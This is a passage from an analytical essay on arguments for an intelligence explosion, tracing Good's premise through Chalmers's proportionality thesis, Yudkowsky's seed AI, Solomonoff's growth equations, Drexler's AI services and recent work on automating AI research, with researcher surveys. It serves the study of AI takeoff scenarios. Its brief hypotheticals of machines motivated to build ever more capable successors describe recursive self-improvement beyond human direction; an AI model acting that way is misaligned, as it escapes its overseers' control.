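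The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argued in *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a response to Chalmers, that intelligence depends on rich, continuous interaction with an environment through the senses and action. He thought a closed system could not reach superhuman intelligence by thinking alone, and expected such intelligence to emerge only from a network that includes people, computers and other technology.

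Loosemore and Goertzel had considered a milder form of this worry, that slow experiments would hold a machine back. They replied that laboratories complain about the cost and scarcity of researchers rather than the slowness of nature. They thought it would be an odd coincidence if science had reached the limits set by researchers and by nature at the same time. They added that more researchers would find faster ways to experiment.

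Even if Heylighen is right, a machine can interact with the world without being better than people at everything. A machine that designs AI systems can train them, run them and learn from the results. That interaction may not be rich enough, but skill at unrelated tasks such as writing poetry would not make it richer.

### Breadth within design

The arguments for breadth are most convincing when they concern the abilities used in designing machines. Good's "all" also covers verse, chess, translation and persuasion, and for many such activities nobody has explained how being worse than the best human would make a machine worse at designing other machines.

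A designer can also need an ability without needing to surpass everyone at it. A designer has to read technical papers, for example, but doesn't have to write better prose than every novelist. The people who build AI systems today manage to do so without being the world's best writers or negotiators. In the numerical example, suppose language is a fifth ingredient but a score above 6 makes no difference to design. A machine that scores 7 on language would then design just as well as if it matched the best human's 10.

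The level of skill required might rise as the machines improve. Coordinating a million copies of a research program could take more skill than any human manager has. This would strengthen the case for breadth, but again only across the skills used in design.

Hendrycks and colleagues treat the two kinds of breadth separately, despite their engine comparison. They define AGI by the abilities of a well-educated adult, and use "Recursive AI" for a system that can carry out all the stages of AI research and development without human help. They list Recursive AI among the types of AI that "can arrive before or after AGI". Their tests for AGI include keeping a musical beat and telling which of two notes is higher, and neither skill has an obvious use in designing a training algorithm.

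*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a similar separation for policy purposes. It recommends tracking fully autonomous AI research as a separate danger, because abilities "will not emerge simultaneously" and a system could threaten national security while being unable to fold clothes or drive a car. Good's premise covers only intellectual activities, so these examples don't count against it. A better counterexample would be a machine that could run an AI laboratory but was poor at storytelling.

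Machines that are skilled at design might still tend to have broad abilities, even if design doesn't require them. Fourati notes that people who do well at one broad mental ability tend to do well at the others. If the same held for machines, whatever made a machine an outstanding designer would probably also make it capable in many other areas, as Good seems to have expected of his artificial brain. The machines that Hendrycks and colleagues tested had much less even abilities. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but zero for storing memories.

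## The view that one ability is enough if it can improve itself

If designing machines requires only some abilities, it should be possible to restate Good's argument using only those. The philosopher David Chalmers did this in 2010 without specifying the abilities in advance. He first restated the argument for intelligence measured on a single scale. He then gave a version that works for any ability, however narrow, provided that a system with more of it is better, by at least the same proportion, at building systems that have it.

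### Intelligence on a single scale

Chalmers calls a machine "AI" if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" if it is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops a system from using its ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision not to use it.

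Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight. The second premise depends on people building AI by a method they can easily extend to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably such a method, but brain emulation may not be, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. McDermott objected that no method extends without limit. Chalmers replied that a small extension is enough to get from AI to AI+, and that more intelligent systems will probably find new methods.

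The third premise is Good's intelligence explosion. Chalmers supports it by mathematical induction, which proves that something holds for every number by showing that it holds for the first and that, if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. He labels the first AI+ as AI₁ and its creator as AI₀, and he writes δ (delta) for the difference in intelligence between them. From AI₁ onward, each machine AIₙ creates a successor, AIₙ₊₁, that is more intelligent by at least δ.

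Suppose the creators' intelligence is 100 and AI₁'s is 110, so δ is 10. The crucial assumption is that a system at least δ more intelligent than its creator can build something at least δ more intelligent than anything its creator can build. The creators built AI₁, which is at 110, so AI₁ can build a machine at 120. That machine also exceeds its creator by 10, so it can build one at 130, and the same reasoning applies at every later stage.

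Steps of this fixed size would take 990 generations to reach 10,000, which is 100 times the human level. A critic could also deny that any number of such steps adds up to AI++. Chalmers notes that this objection can be avoided by treating δ as a ratio and requiring AI++ to be a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. Each machine in the example would then be 10% more intelligent than the last, and 49 generations would be enough.

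The induction doesn't establish how long each step would take. Chalmers expects the later steps to be quick because AI+ would run on much faster hardware than the brain. In an idealised case, each machine needs two years of its own subjective time to build a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. The stages take two years, one year, six months and so on, so the whole series fits within four years. He accepts that the laws of physics would eventually stop the series.

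### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers's crucial assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis, is that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises in proportion.

An AI+ has only a high overall score, which doesn't guarantee skill at design, so the thesis requires a link between intelligence and design ability in every generation. It also requires that the gains not shrink.

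Chalmers thinks a 10% increase in abilities related to intelligence would probably lead to many breakthroughs, and so to a gain of well over 10% in the next generation. He points out that fairly small differences among people make a large difference to what they design. Alan Turing's design ability produced the computer, while an average person's produces nothing of importance. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the thesis requires products that are better designers than their makers, and Turing's computer was not a better designer than Turing.

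Another worry is that designers who improve machines only by small changes may reach a design that no small change improves, though better designs exist. Chalmers replies that a design can be changed in a great many directions, so such dead ends should be rarer, and that an intelligent designer can also identify a promising design that differs by more than a small change and go straight to it.

Chalmers offers these as reasons to find the thesis plausible, not as proof. In his 2012 reply, he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper had focused on the thesis, because he suspected his argument's success largely depended on it. Thorstad has since argued that growth assumptions of this kind lack support.

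The thesis only has to hold for some systems. Chalmers says it is enough to find some property φ (phi) such that people can build an AI+ with φ and each machine with φ can build a better one with φ. The thesis also only has to hold until machines reach superintelligence. If 100 increases are enough to get there, it can fail after the hundredth.

### Two roles for intelligence

All this assumes that intelligence is a single quantity that people and machines have in different amounts. Some researchers deny that such a quantity exists, and others doubt that a measure that works for people would work for machines. Chalmers therefore gave a second version of the argument, "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence", which refers only to specific abilities that one can compare between systems.

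In the first version, intelligence has two roles. It enables each machine to build the next, and it makes the outcome matter. Chalmers assigns these roles to two abilities, G and H. G is a self-amplifying ability, which means that an increase in it brings at least a proportionate increase in the power to build systems that have it. H is a correlated ability that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough. If people can also build systems with more G than they have, then unless defeaters prevent it, G will explode and H will explode with it.

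His examples of abilities people care about include doing science, creating weapons, taking over the world, bringing about world peace and being happy. Most of these don't amplify themselves. A brilliant peacemaker, for example, has no special talent for building better peacemakers. Such abilities will explode only if they are connected to one that does amplify itself.

These assumptions involve a comparison with people only for G, so none of them requires a machine that surpasses people at everything. Good's definition covered both G and H, because a machine superior at all intellectual activities has G, whatever G turns out to be, and every intellectual ability that could serve as H.

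Three commentators feared that AI would lack something essential to human intelligence, namely understanding, embodiment or culture. Chalmers replied that understanding can stand in for intelligence in the argument, as any ability can, and that systems with greater understanding will be able to create systems with greater understanding still. He added that designers can build in a body and a social environment if those turn out to be necessary. The substitution keeps the argument valid, but it doesn't show that understanding amplifies itself, and each new candidate for G needs its own evidence that it does.

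The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be too human-centred. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would still be very important. This answer works well for H, which is by definition something people care about, but it helps less with G, because an ability can matter a great deal to people without contributing anything to building machines.

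### The proof

Chalmers makes the second version exact with a few definitions.

- A parameter gives every cognitive system a positive number. It measures an ability if a system gets a higher number than another exactly when it has more of the ability.
- G′(x), read "G prime of x", is the highest level of G that system x can build into another system.
- G strictly tracks H if, whenever G(a) is greater than G(b), H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b). So if one system has 20% more G than another, it has at least 20% more H.
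- G loosely tracks H if, for every level of H, there is some level of G above which every system exceeds that level of H.
- G is self-amplifying relative to x if G′(x) is greater than G(x) and G strictly tracks G′ among x's successors. The successors are the systems created in a sequence that starts from x and has ever-higher levels of G.

The proof starts with people as AI₀. As an invented example, if people have a G of 10 and can build machines with a G of up to 12, then G′(AI₀) is 12.

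1. People build AI₁, with a G of 12. The ratio δ is 12 ÷ 10, or 1.2.
2. AI₁ has 1.2 times as much G as people, so by strict tracking it has at least 1.2 times as much G′. It can build machines with a G of at least 1.2 × 12, or 14.4.
3. AI₁ builds AI₂, with a G of 14.4. This is again 1.2 times the previous level, so AI₂ can build machines with a G of at least 17.28.
4. In general, G(AIₙ₊₁) ≥ δ × G(AIₙ). After n generations G is at least 10 × 1.2ⁿ, which eventually passes any level.
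5. If G loosely tracks H, then H eventually passes any level too.

Step 2 compares a machine with its human makers, so strict tracking has to hold between people and machines as well as among machines.

The condition for strict tracking assumes a lot. It is equivalent to the claim that G′(x)/G(x), the ratio between the best system x can build and x itself, never falls as G rises. Under this condition, if people can build machines 20% better than themselves, every later machine can also build one at least 20% better than itself, and the explosion follows by repeated multiplication.

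Neither part of the definition of "self-amplifying" implies the other. In the imaginary world where designers can build machines only up to 90% of their own level, the ratio is always 0.9, so G strictly tracks G′, but the process never starts. In the halving series (10, 20, 25, 27.5), people can build something better than themselves, but the ratio drops from 2 to 1.25 and then to 1.1, so G does not strictly track G′.

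The choice of scale can hide such a failure. Rescaling the halving series into a doubling one keeps the systems in the same order, so by the definition above the new numbers measure the same ability. On the new scale, that ability strictly tracks G′. Chalmers mentions in passing that one might also require the numbers to correspond to degrees of the ability. Without that requirement, the proof could show that the numbers grow without limit even if the ability itself barely changes.

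Loose tracking is much weaker than strict tracking. Suppose H is persuasion, which starts at 5 while the best human scores 10, and rises by one point each time G doubles. It reaches 10 after G has doubled five times, which takes 20 generations if G grows by 20% per generation. Growth this slow still counts as loose tracking, but persuasion that levels off at 8 does not. Chalmers sums up loose tracking as requiring that a large enough increase in G can always produce some small increase in H. Taken literally, that would allow ever-smaller increases that never take H past a ceiling. His formal definition, which the proof relies on, rules this out.

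### How narrow G can be

Chalmers suggests programming ability as an example of G and some specific reasoning ability as H. He finds it "not unreasonable" to think that people can create systems that program better than they do, that those systems can create even better ones, and that reasoning ability will rise with programming ability.

However, programming alone might be too narrow. If poor judgement about which ideas to try holds design back, G could rise while G′ stayed the same, and programming would not be self-amplifying.

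Two of the ways Chalmers weakens his assumptions bear on this problem. One is to let two abilities amplify each other, so that high levels of both lead to significantly higher levels of each. Programming and judgement could form such a pair, and the same reasoning allows larger groups. An argument could therefore rely on any number of abilities, from one to Good's "all". The number needed depends on what it takes to build a better machine.

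The other is to restrict the argument to a class of systems with the property φ, such as those with a certain architecture. The tracking then has to hold only within the class, but each machine has to be able to build a better one in the same class. If judgement always rose along with programming in some class, programming could serve as G after all. But the members of that class might well be broad minds, so a proof stated only in terms of programming doesn't show that the machines are narrow. Someone who thinks that only an all-round machine could design its successor can accept the proof and say that φ is generality.

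A third weakening limits the number of generations for which G has to amplify itself. If superhuman G means a hundredfold increase, log_δ 100 generations are enough, which is 26 when δ is 1.2. If the required increase in H takes a thousandfold increase in G, the number is log_δ 1000, or 38 for the same δ.

Chalmers's last weakening is that systems with a lot of G don't need to have H themselves, as long as they can build systems that do, a capacity he calls H′. He doesn't find it especially plausible that better designers will be happier, but he finds it somewhat more plausible that they will be better at creating happy systems. The happy systems could be offshoots that take no part in designing the next generation. Likewise, a machine that is brilliant at design but bad at persuasion might build a separate machine that persuades well.

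### Starting below the human level

Chalmers's remark that the process could begin far below the human level covers two cases. The system might be weak overall but have more G than any human, for example if it is a superb programmer that can do little else. Or it might have less G than people and still be able to build something better than itself. In the proof, G is self-amplifying relative to a starting system that doesn't have to be human. Suppose the human level of G is 10, and a machine with a G of 3 could build one 20% better. If each successor could do the same, the seventh would be above the human level.

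Examples of the second case are scarce. Chalmers mentions biological evolution, in which less intelligent creatures gave rise to more intelligent ones, but only as an indirect example, because this happened through reproduction and natural selection. He also mentions self-improving programs called "Gödel machines", which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had described in theory in 2003. Schmidhuber wrote in his commentary that AI research was close to an intelligence explosion and that these machines had already made good progress towards one. Chalmers was cautious because their implementation lagged far behind the theory.

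Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already considered what such a system would need at the start. In an online message, *Re: seed AI* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he said he had invented the term "seed AI" for an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. His main account of the idea is in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), which describes a seed AI as one designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". The survey *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) places this definition alongside passages from Good and Vinge.

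Yudkowsky did not think that a seed AI could begin as a narrow program. He wrote that the idea was "not a workaround that avoids the challenge of general intelligence". He believed that general intelligence comes from many specialised parts that depend on one another, and that a seed AI would need a complete set of them, even if each was primitive. Such a mind might be far less capable than a person, but the range of its parts would make it general.

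Yudkowsky's reason was that a system can improve itself only as far as it understands itself. He described four stages. At first, the AI can only rearrange its code without changing the underlying method, as a compiler does when it makes a program run faster. Next, it understands what a piece of code is for, so it can replace one method with another that serves the same purpose. Then it can relate the usefulness of its mental processes to particular algorithms, and invent and test new ones. Finally, it understands how its parts together produce intelligence, and it can add a part that contributes in a new way. He expected a program without significant intelligence to stay at the first stage.

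Chalmers's argument requires less self-understanding than Yudkowsky's. When the AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that designing a superhuman system requires complete self-knowledge, Chalmers replied that artificial evolution and machine learning can produce systems that their makers don't fully understand. The two positions are compatible because Yudkowsky was describing only one kind of design.

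Yudkowsky also distinguished strong self-improvement from the weak kind found in the growth of human culture. In culture, knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, but the brains that do the work have stayed much the same. In strong self-improvement, the changes make the improver more intelligent. But a seed AI would start with very little intelligence, so human programmers would do almost all the work at first. He therefore thought that nobody could count on exponential growth from an unintelligent core.

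He did expect AI to overtake people at programming before it equalled them in general intelligence. He compared human programmers to blind painters, because people have no sense for perceiving code directly, as they have sight for perceiving a scene. Nobody had built such a sense, but he conjectured that an AI could have one and so "may not need to wait for human-equivalent general intelligence" to program better than people do. Such an AI would nearly meet the design-only premise without meeting the generality premise.

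Elsewhere he allowed for an even narrower start. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) argues that a cautious forecaster assumes self-improvement takes off only near human-level intelligence, but that someone trying to make AI safe should assume systems "without general intelligence" can set it off, just as a bridge engineer plans for more and heavier traffic than anyone expects. In 2002 Yudkowsky still thought aiming for general intelligence was the best strategy, but he conceded that in theory it might not be required, since evolution had managed without it.

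His test for whether self-improvement would continue differs from the proportionality thesis. He compared self-improvement to climbing a ladder on which each rung has to reveal enough new improvements to reach the next, and to a row of dominoes, where the effect of pushing the first depends on how the others stand. Each gain may then be larger or smaller than the improvement that caused it, as long as it is big enough to set off another. This allows uneven progress that strict proportionality would exclude, but it gives no way to tell in advance how long self-improvement will continue.

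Yudkowsky also had a counterpart to H. He pictured a mind's abilities as a surface with hills and spikes, and wrote that a spike in learning or self-improvement "tends to raise the rest of the ability surface". He gave no measurements of this tendency. Progress across the whole surface may also be hard to judge. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, points out that a change to general-purpose software may improve one area and worsen another, so it is hard to show that the software has improved. Improving a single G avoids this difficulty, although someone still has to measure G.

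In another online message, *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, Yudkowsky (2006) said that many of his opinions had changed since he wrote the 2002 account.

### The obstacles that "all" had hidden

Chalmers divides the possible obstacles to an intelligence explosion into three kinds. With structural obstacles, no ability amplifies itself enough. With correlation obstacles, one ability does, but the abilities people care about don't improve with it. With manifestation obstacles, systems can build better successors but don't. The table shows how his classification applies to Good's definition and to the design-only premise.

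| Obstacle | Kind | Good's definition | Design-only premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ability is at or near the upper limit | Structural | Ruled out | Only partly ruled out |
| People can't build anything better than themselves | Structural | Ruled out if people built the machine | Ruled out for design if people built the machine |
| Gains shrink from one generation to the next | Structural | Possible | Possible |
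| Other abilities don't rise with design ability | Correlation | Ruled out for the first machine | Possible |
| Machines or people don't use the ability | Manifestation | Possible | Possible |

The first two obstacles disappear once one assumes that the machine exists. A machine that far surpasses people shows that human ability is not near the limit, though one that is only slightly better at design shows just that there is some room above people, perhaps not much. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord raised a different obstacle, arguing that an ordinary computer can never create a machine that solves problems beyond the reach of all ordinary computers. Chalmers replied that an explosion doesn't require such a machine. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all fall within what ordinary computers can do, and there is no reason to think that Einstein is near the top of that range.

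Chalmers considers diminishing returns the most serious structural obstacle, and generality doesn't remove it. But he says speed could make up for some of the loss. In his reply, he imagines a being no cleverer than a group of geniuses that does in one second what the Manhattan Project did in five years. He thinks such a being would be many levels beyond people even if its methods of thought had stopped improving.

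Chalmers thinks manifestation obstacles are the most likely to prevent an explosion. Some arise from circumstances, such as a disaster or a shortage of resources. He notes that most feedback loops in nature run out of energy or some other resource, but he expects enough energy for many generations of machines. Other obstacles arise from motivation. People may decide not to build AI+, governments may forbid it, or the machines may not be motivated to build successors. If the first AI+ greatly valued creating better machines, that could be enough to start the process, but other AI+ systems might hold back a later one with the same value. When he raised government prevention with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the United States would not try it, because trying would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first.

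The correlation obstacle is easy to miss in Good's argument, because his word "all" means that the machine has the other abilities from the start. Chalmers gives the example of programming ability that explodes without a matching rise in the ability to solve scientific or social problems, wage war or make peace.

His main answer relies on H′, the capacity to build systems that have a given ability. Even if skill at design correlates only weakly with the ability itself, it should correlate more strongly with H′. He suspects that enough abilities will improve along with skill at design to make any explosion interesting, but he calls the extent of the correlation "a substantive open question". He also warns that abilities that correlate in people may not correlate in machines.

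## The view that automated AI research is enough

Chalmers left open which ability would improve itself, and he treated it as something a single machine has. Other authors start from AI research and ask what happens once machines take it over. This research covers everything that goes into making AI systems better: code, experiments, data, training methods and the choice of what to try. Any number of machines can share the work. None has to surpass people at everything, and in some versions of the view no single machine has to surpass anyone.

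### Solomonoff's ten thousand machines

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference, gave an early version of this view twenty years after Good's paper. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) set out seven milestones and guessed when the field would reach them.

| Milestone | What it consists of | Solomonoff's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth study group, where the modern field began | 1956 |
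| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years after 1985, more likely 2 to 25 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it reads | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
| E | A machine with nearly a person's problem-solving capacity, in the areas it was designed for | A few years after C and D |
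| F | A machine with nearly the capacity of the computer science community | About 10 years after E |
| G | A machine with many times the capacity of that community | About 11 years after F |

The machine at milestone E roughly equals one person, and only in certain areas, which Solomonoff wanted to be mathematics and science at first, "computer science in particular". From then on he measured machines against the whole computer science community, meaning the creative scientists and engineers who advance the subject, whom he numbered at several thousand at most. To get from E to F, people would build ten thousand duplicates of the first machine. Training the first would be very expensive, but copying its memory to the others would cost little.

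Solomonoff did think the machine needed some breadth. He placed a general theory of problem solving and the ability to read English before milestone E, and he doubted that a large collection of expert systems (programs built from many facts about one field) would be a good substitute. He also reported that attempts at self-improvement had so far gone badly. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's program, the General Problem Solver, had failed to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had not found good rules of thumb for itself.

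His growth argument has two equations. Let c be the size of the research community, people and machines together, starting at 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and let R be the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = a × c.

The first equation describes how spending adds machines, and adds them faster as computing gets cheaper. The second makes the rate at which computing gets cheaper proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set the constant a at about 0.173, so that the original community doubles x every four years. A community twice as large doubles it in two. Together the equations give

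dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Because of the squared term, c becomes infinite after a finite time for any positive R. If R is 0.1, so that a year's spending at the starting price buys a tenth of the human community's capacity, this takes about 11 years. Most of the growth comes at the end. The community doubles in a little over five years, reaches ten times its original size in just under ten years, and reaches a hundred times about a year later.

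Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, and settled for growth of "at least 100" times, which was his milestone G. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion. At the rate of improvement at the time, that price would fall to $100 million in 40 years. The final 11 years would then start in 2025 and reach the infinite point in about 2036.

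The argument depends mostly on the second equation, which is the weaker one. It assumes that the same community always improves computers by the same percentage per year, however much it has improved them already. Chan and colleagues point out that in computer hardware, as in agriculture and drug development, maintaining the same rate of progress has required substantially more researchers over time. Solomonoff saw part of the problem, writing that past improvement had depended on radically new technologies, and that for those not yet discovered "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

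### Services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, restated Good's argument without a single ultraintelligent machine. He quoted the second half of Good's inference but gave it a new premise, that AI systems could outperform people "in the task of AI development". On this premise, AI systems could produce Good's "even better machines" without surpassing people in all intellectual activities.

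Drexler divided AI development into loosely connected tasks, such as devising training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network architectures and designing chips. He held that none of these "requires universal competence". A separate system could provide each as a service, and some services would coordinate others. The systems that build AI are products of AI research, so better research improves them. No system has to rewrite itself for this to happen, so Drexler preferred to speak of the recursive improvement of a technology.

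He thought a single self-improving agent would be harder to build than a collection of services. Combining functions in one agent does not make them simpler, and requiring them to be tightly integrated adds to the difficulty. Automated research could produce an agent with general superhuman abilities, but would not need one.

Drexler also objected to Good's definition of intelligence because it mentions only performance. We call an expert intelligent for performing well, but we also call a child intelligent for learning quickly. The two usually go together in people, but AI developers routinely separate them by training a system and then releasing a fixed version that does its job without learning more. They can also pool the experience of many copies and use it to train the next version. Good had pictured one machine that would learn like a child and then design its successor. On Drexler's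 account, the system that learns, the system that designs and the finished product can all be different systems.

His translation example helps answer the worry that design needs breadth. A translation system would do better if it knew psychology, history and chemistry, but it would use this knowledge only to translate. Similarly, a research service might need to know a great deal without being able to do many things.

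Dividing the work among services does not get rid of weak ingredients, however. If no service can judge which ideas are worth trying, people have to do it, and their pace limits the whole process. Suppose machines did nine tenths of AI research instantly and people did the last tenth at their old speed. Research would go only ten times faster. If the human share fell to a hundredth, it would go a hundred times faster. Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come", and he described full automation as a limit that research would approach gradually. He argued that this limit is reachable because if machines can take over any given set of human tasks, they can take over the tasks of AI research too. That is a reason to think full automation is possible, but not a basis for predicting when machines will take over the last tasks.

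In Drexler's account, generality is a result rather than a premise. A collection of services that can develop any new service on request can, in effect, do anything, even though no single system in it can. This is close to Chalmers's suggestion that a good designer may be able to build something with an ability the designer lacks.

A follow-up four years later, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, repeats that self-transforming agents "have no natural role in recursive improvement". By then AI companies were building large language models, a single one of which can write code, translate and draft plans. So developers have not kept to a separate specialist for each task, as the division into services might suggest they would. That counts more against Drexler's picture of the systems than against his inference, since the breadth of these models may be convenient but unnecessary for AI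 research.

### A workforce that builds its successors

More recent authors have applied the idea to AI companies. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that fully automating AI research could set off a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better software alone, with the stock of computer chips held fixed. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) call AI that can fully automate AI research "ASARA", short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation". The definition doesn't require any ability outside AI research.

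Davidson and Houlden suppose, for example, that such AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. That is 900 times as much thinking per researcher. This is a large departure from Good, whose machine had to be far better than the best person, because the advantage here lies entirely in numbers and speed.

Chan and colleagues, who cite Good's paper, describe the mechanism as a feedback loop. As AI systems get better and faster at AI research, they in effect enlarge the research workforce, which then produces better AI systems that enlarge it again. Software improvements make the loop quick because a company can put an improved system to work on research almost at once, whereas getting factories ready to make better hardware usually takes years.

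To gauge how large the automated workforce might be, Chan and colleagues estimate in a supplementary calculation that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. They count 500,000 tokens as a researcher's day of work, because models produced about that many in runs of up to eight hours in one test of AI research skills. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands of people a frontier company employs, though they allow for a factor of ten either way.

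The division assumes that a system as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems do. It also counts eight hours of machine output as a day of research, whatever its quality. But even if the central estimate were a hundred times too high, 200,000 researchers would remain. The workforce could also grow quickly. Chan and colleagues calculate that under full automation, efficiency gains at the current rate would multiply it by 100 within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

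Whether progress then accelerates depends on how fast it gets harder. Chan and colleagues write the growth of software quality, S, as

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × E^λ,

where E is the effective research workforce. The exponent λ describes how much a larger workforce adds to output, and β how much harder progress becomes as software improves. Under full automation they take E to be proportional to S, which makes the percentage growth rate of software proportional to S^(λ−β). It rises over time if λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, or r: how many times the effective research workforce doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if it is below, and Chan and colleagues think the limited data favour a value above 1.

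In these terms, Solomonoff's second equation sets λ at 1 and β at zero. It therefore assumes that past progress never makes further progress harder, which guarantees an explosion. Chan and colleagues treat whether an explosion would occur as a question for measurement. Their r plays roughly the same role for a workforce as Chalmers's proportionality thesis does for a single line of machines, but they require only that the growing workforce outpace the growing difficulty at each stage.

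How S translates into E depends on whether better software provides more researchers or better ones. If it makes the same system cheaper to run, a company can run proportionally more copies. If it makes the system more capable, calculating E requires an assumption about how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number still rises in proportion, but call this assumption potentially questionable. They add that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius, in which case gains in capability would count for more than the formula allows.

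In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill (2025) makes a related argument about all kinds of research. Global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking done by AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that done by people. Suppose, with invented figures, that people supply 100 units of research and add 4% a year, while machines supply 1 unit and multiply their contribution by ten each year. The total grows by 13% in the first year, 83% in the second, and more than fivefold in the third. Machines supply little of the research until their contribution rivals the human one, and soon afterwards they supply nearly all of it.

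MacAskill concludes that a century of technological progress could happen in a decade. Growth in computing power and other human investment could produce this speedup, so the argument doesn't depend on machines designing better machines. But it does require broader AI abilities than the arguments about AI research alone, because it assumes AI that can substitute for human researchers across many sciences.

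### What surveys asked AI researchers

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The survey, run in autumn 2023, asked some of them how likely a version of the argument was to be broadly correct. This version began "If AI systems do nearly all research and development" and claimed that improvements in AI would then speed up technology, including AI itself, and that within five years this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster.

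The median answer in 2023 was 41–60%, from 299 respondents. It was the same in the surveys of 2016, with 232 respondents, and 2022, with 386. All three surveys came before AI systems did much AI research, so researchers had little to observe when they gave their expectations about the argument.

Grace and colleagues asked what would happen after "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a generality premise. It is broader than Good's in one way, because it includes physical tasks, but it does not require machines to be far better than humans. The argument didn't need this premise, because it uses only the machines' share of research and development. Respondents who thought that machines would take over research long before they could do everything else had no way to say so.

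Other answers suggest that researchers distinguished fast technological progress from AI surpassing humans at everything. The median respondent in 2023 gave an 80% chance of explosive technological progress within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence, but a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans across professions by then. The corresponding chances within two years were 20% and 10%.

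One survey result counts against any argument from a larger workforce. Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade if any one of five inputs had been halved. Respondents thought that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have mattered least, and that halving the fall in computing costs would have mattered most. Chan and colleagues, however, expect that progress would slow dramatically with a tenth as many human researchers. The two views are compatible because a tenth is much less than a half. The survey answers are also noisy. So many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspected some had misunderstood the question.

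*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that researchers remain divided on whether an intelligence explosion is possible. It defines one as AI developing more advanced AI, which does the same "faster and better than the last time". This definition omits the comparison with people.

### One person or a whole community

Good compared his machine with "any man however clever", but communities design machines. A machine that is better at design than any individual may still be worse at it than all its makers working together.

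The AI researcher François Chollet pressed this point in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that "the intelligence of a single human, over a single lifetime, cannot design intelligence" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018), since none of the billions of people who have lived has done it. In his own summary, which Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, human intelligence lies mostly outside the brain, in civilisation. Brains are modules in this larger system, which has been improving itself for a long time.

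The science fiction writer Ted Chiang reached a similar view in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021). He suggested that it might take an IQ of 300 to raise anyone's intelligence at all, and that a person with that IQ might raise other people's only to 200. That would be an amazing accomplishment, but intelligence would then plateau, because nobody with an IQ of 200 could raise anyone's intelligence further. Chiang did think that recursive improvement happens, but in human civilisation as a whole rather than in individuals, as de Vries reports in *Until Its Time Comes*.

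The billions of lives Chollet cites are weaker evidence than they seem, because hardly any of those people tried to design an intelligence, and nobody before the 1940s had an electronic computer to try it on. His argument also concerns a person designing an intelligence alone, whereas a machine researcher would start with the published papers, the existing code and a working AI system, and would only have to improve on them. Individual human researchers find improvements from the same starting point.

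In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky pointed, among other things, to the recent and very fast rise in machines' ability at Go, which involved nothing he would call a seed AI. Go players had built up their knowledge as a community over many centuries, so the case shows that a machine can overtake a community at one activity. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and a program can easily play millions of games against itself. AI research lacks these advantages when the only real test of an idea is a large training run.

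The objection still defeats one step in Good's argument. If a company with 2,000 researchers adds one machine that does the work of ten of its best people, the machine far surpasses any individual but enlarges the workforce by only about half a per cent, so no intelligence explosion follows. Making the machine equally brilliant at poetry and chess would not change this, so the generality premise does not answer the objection.

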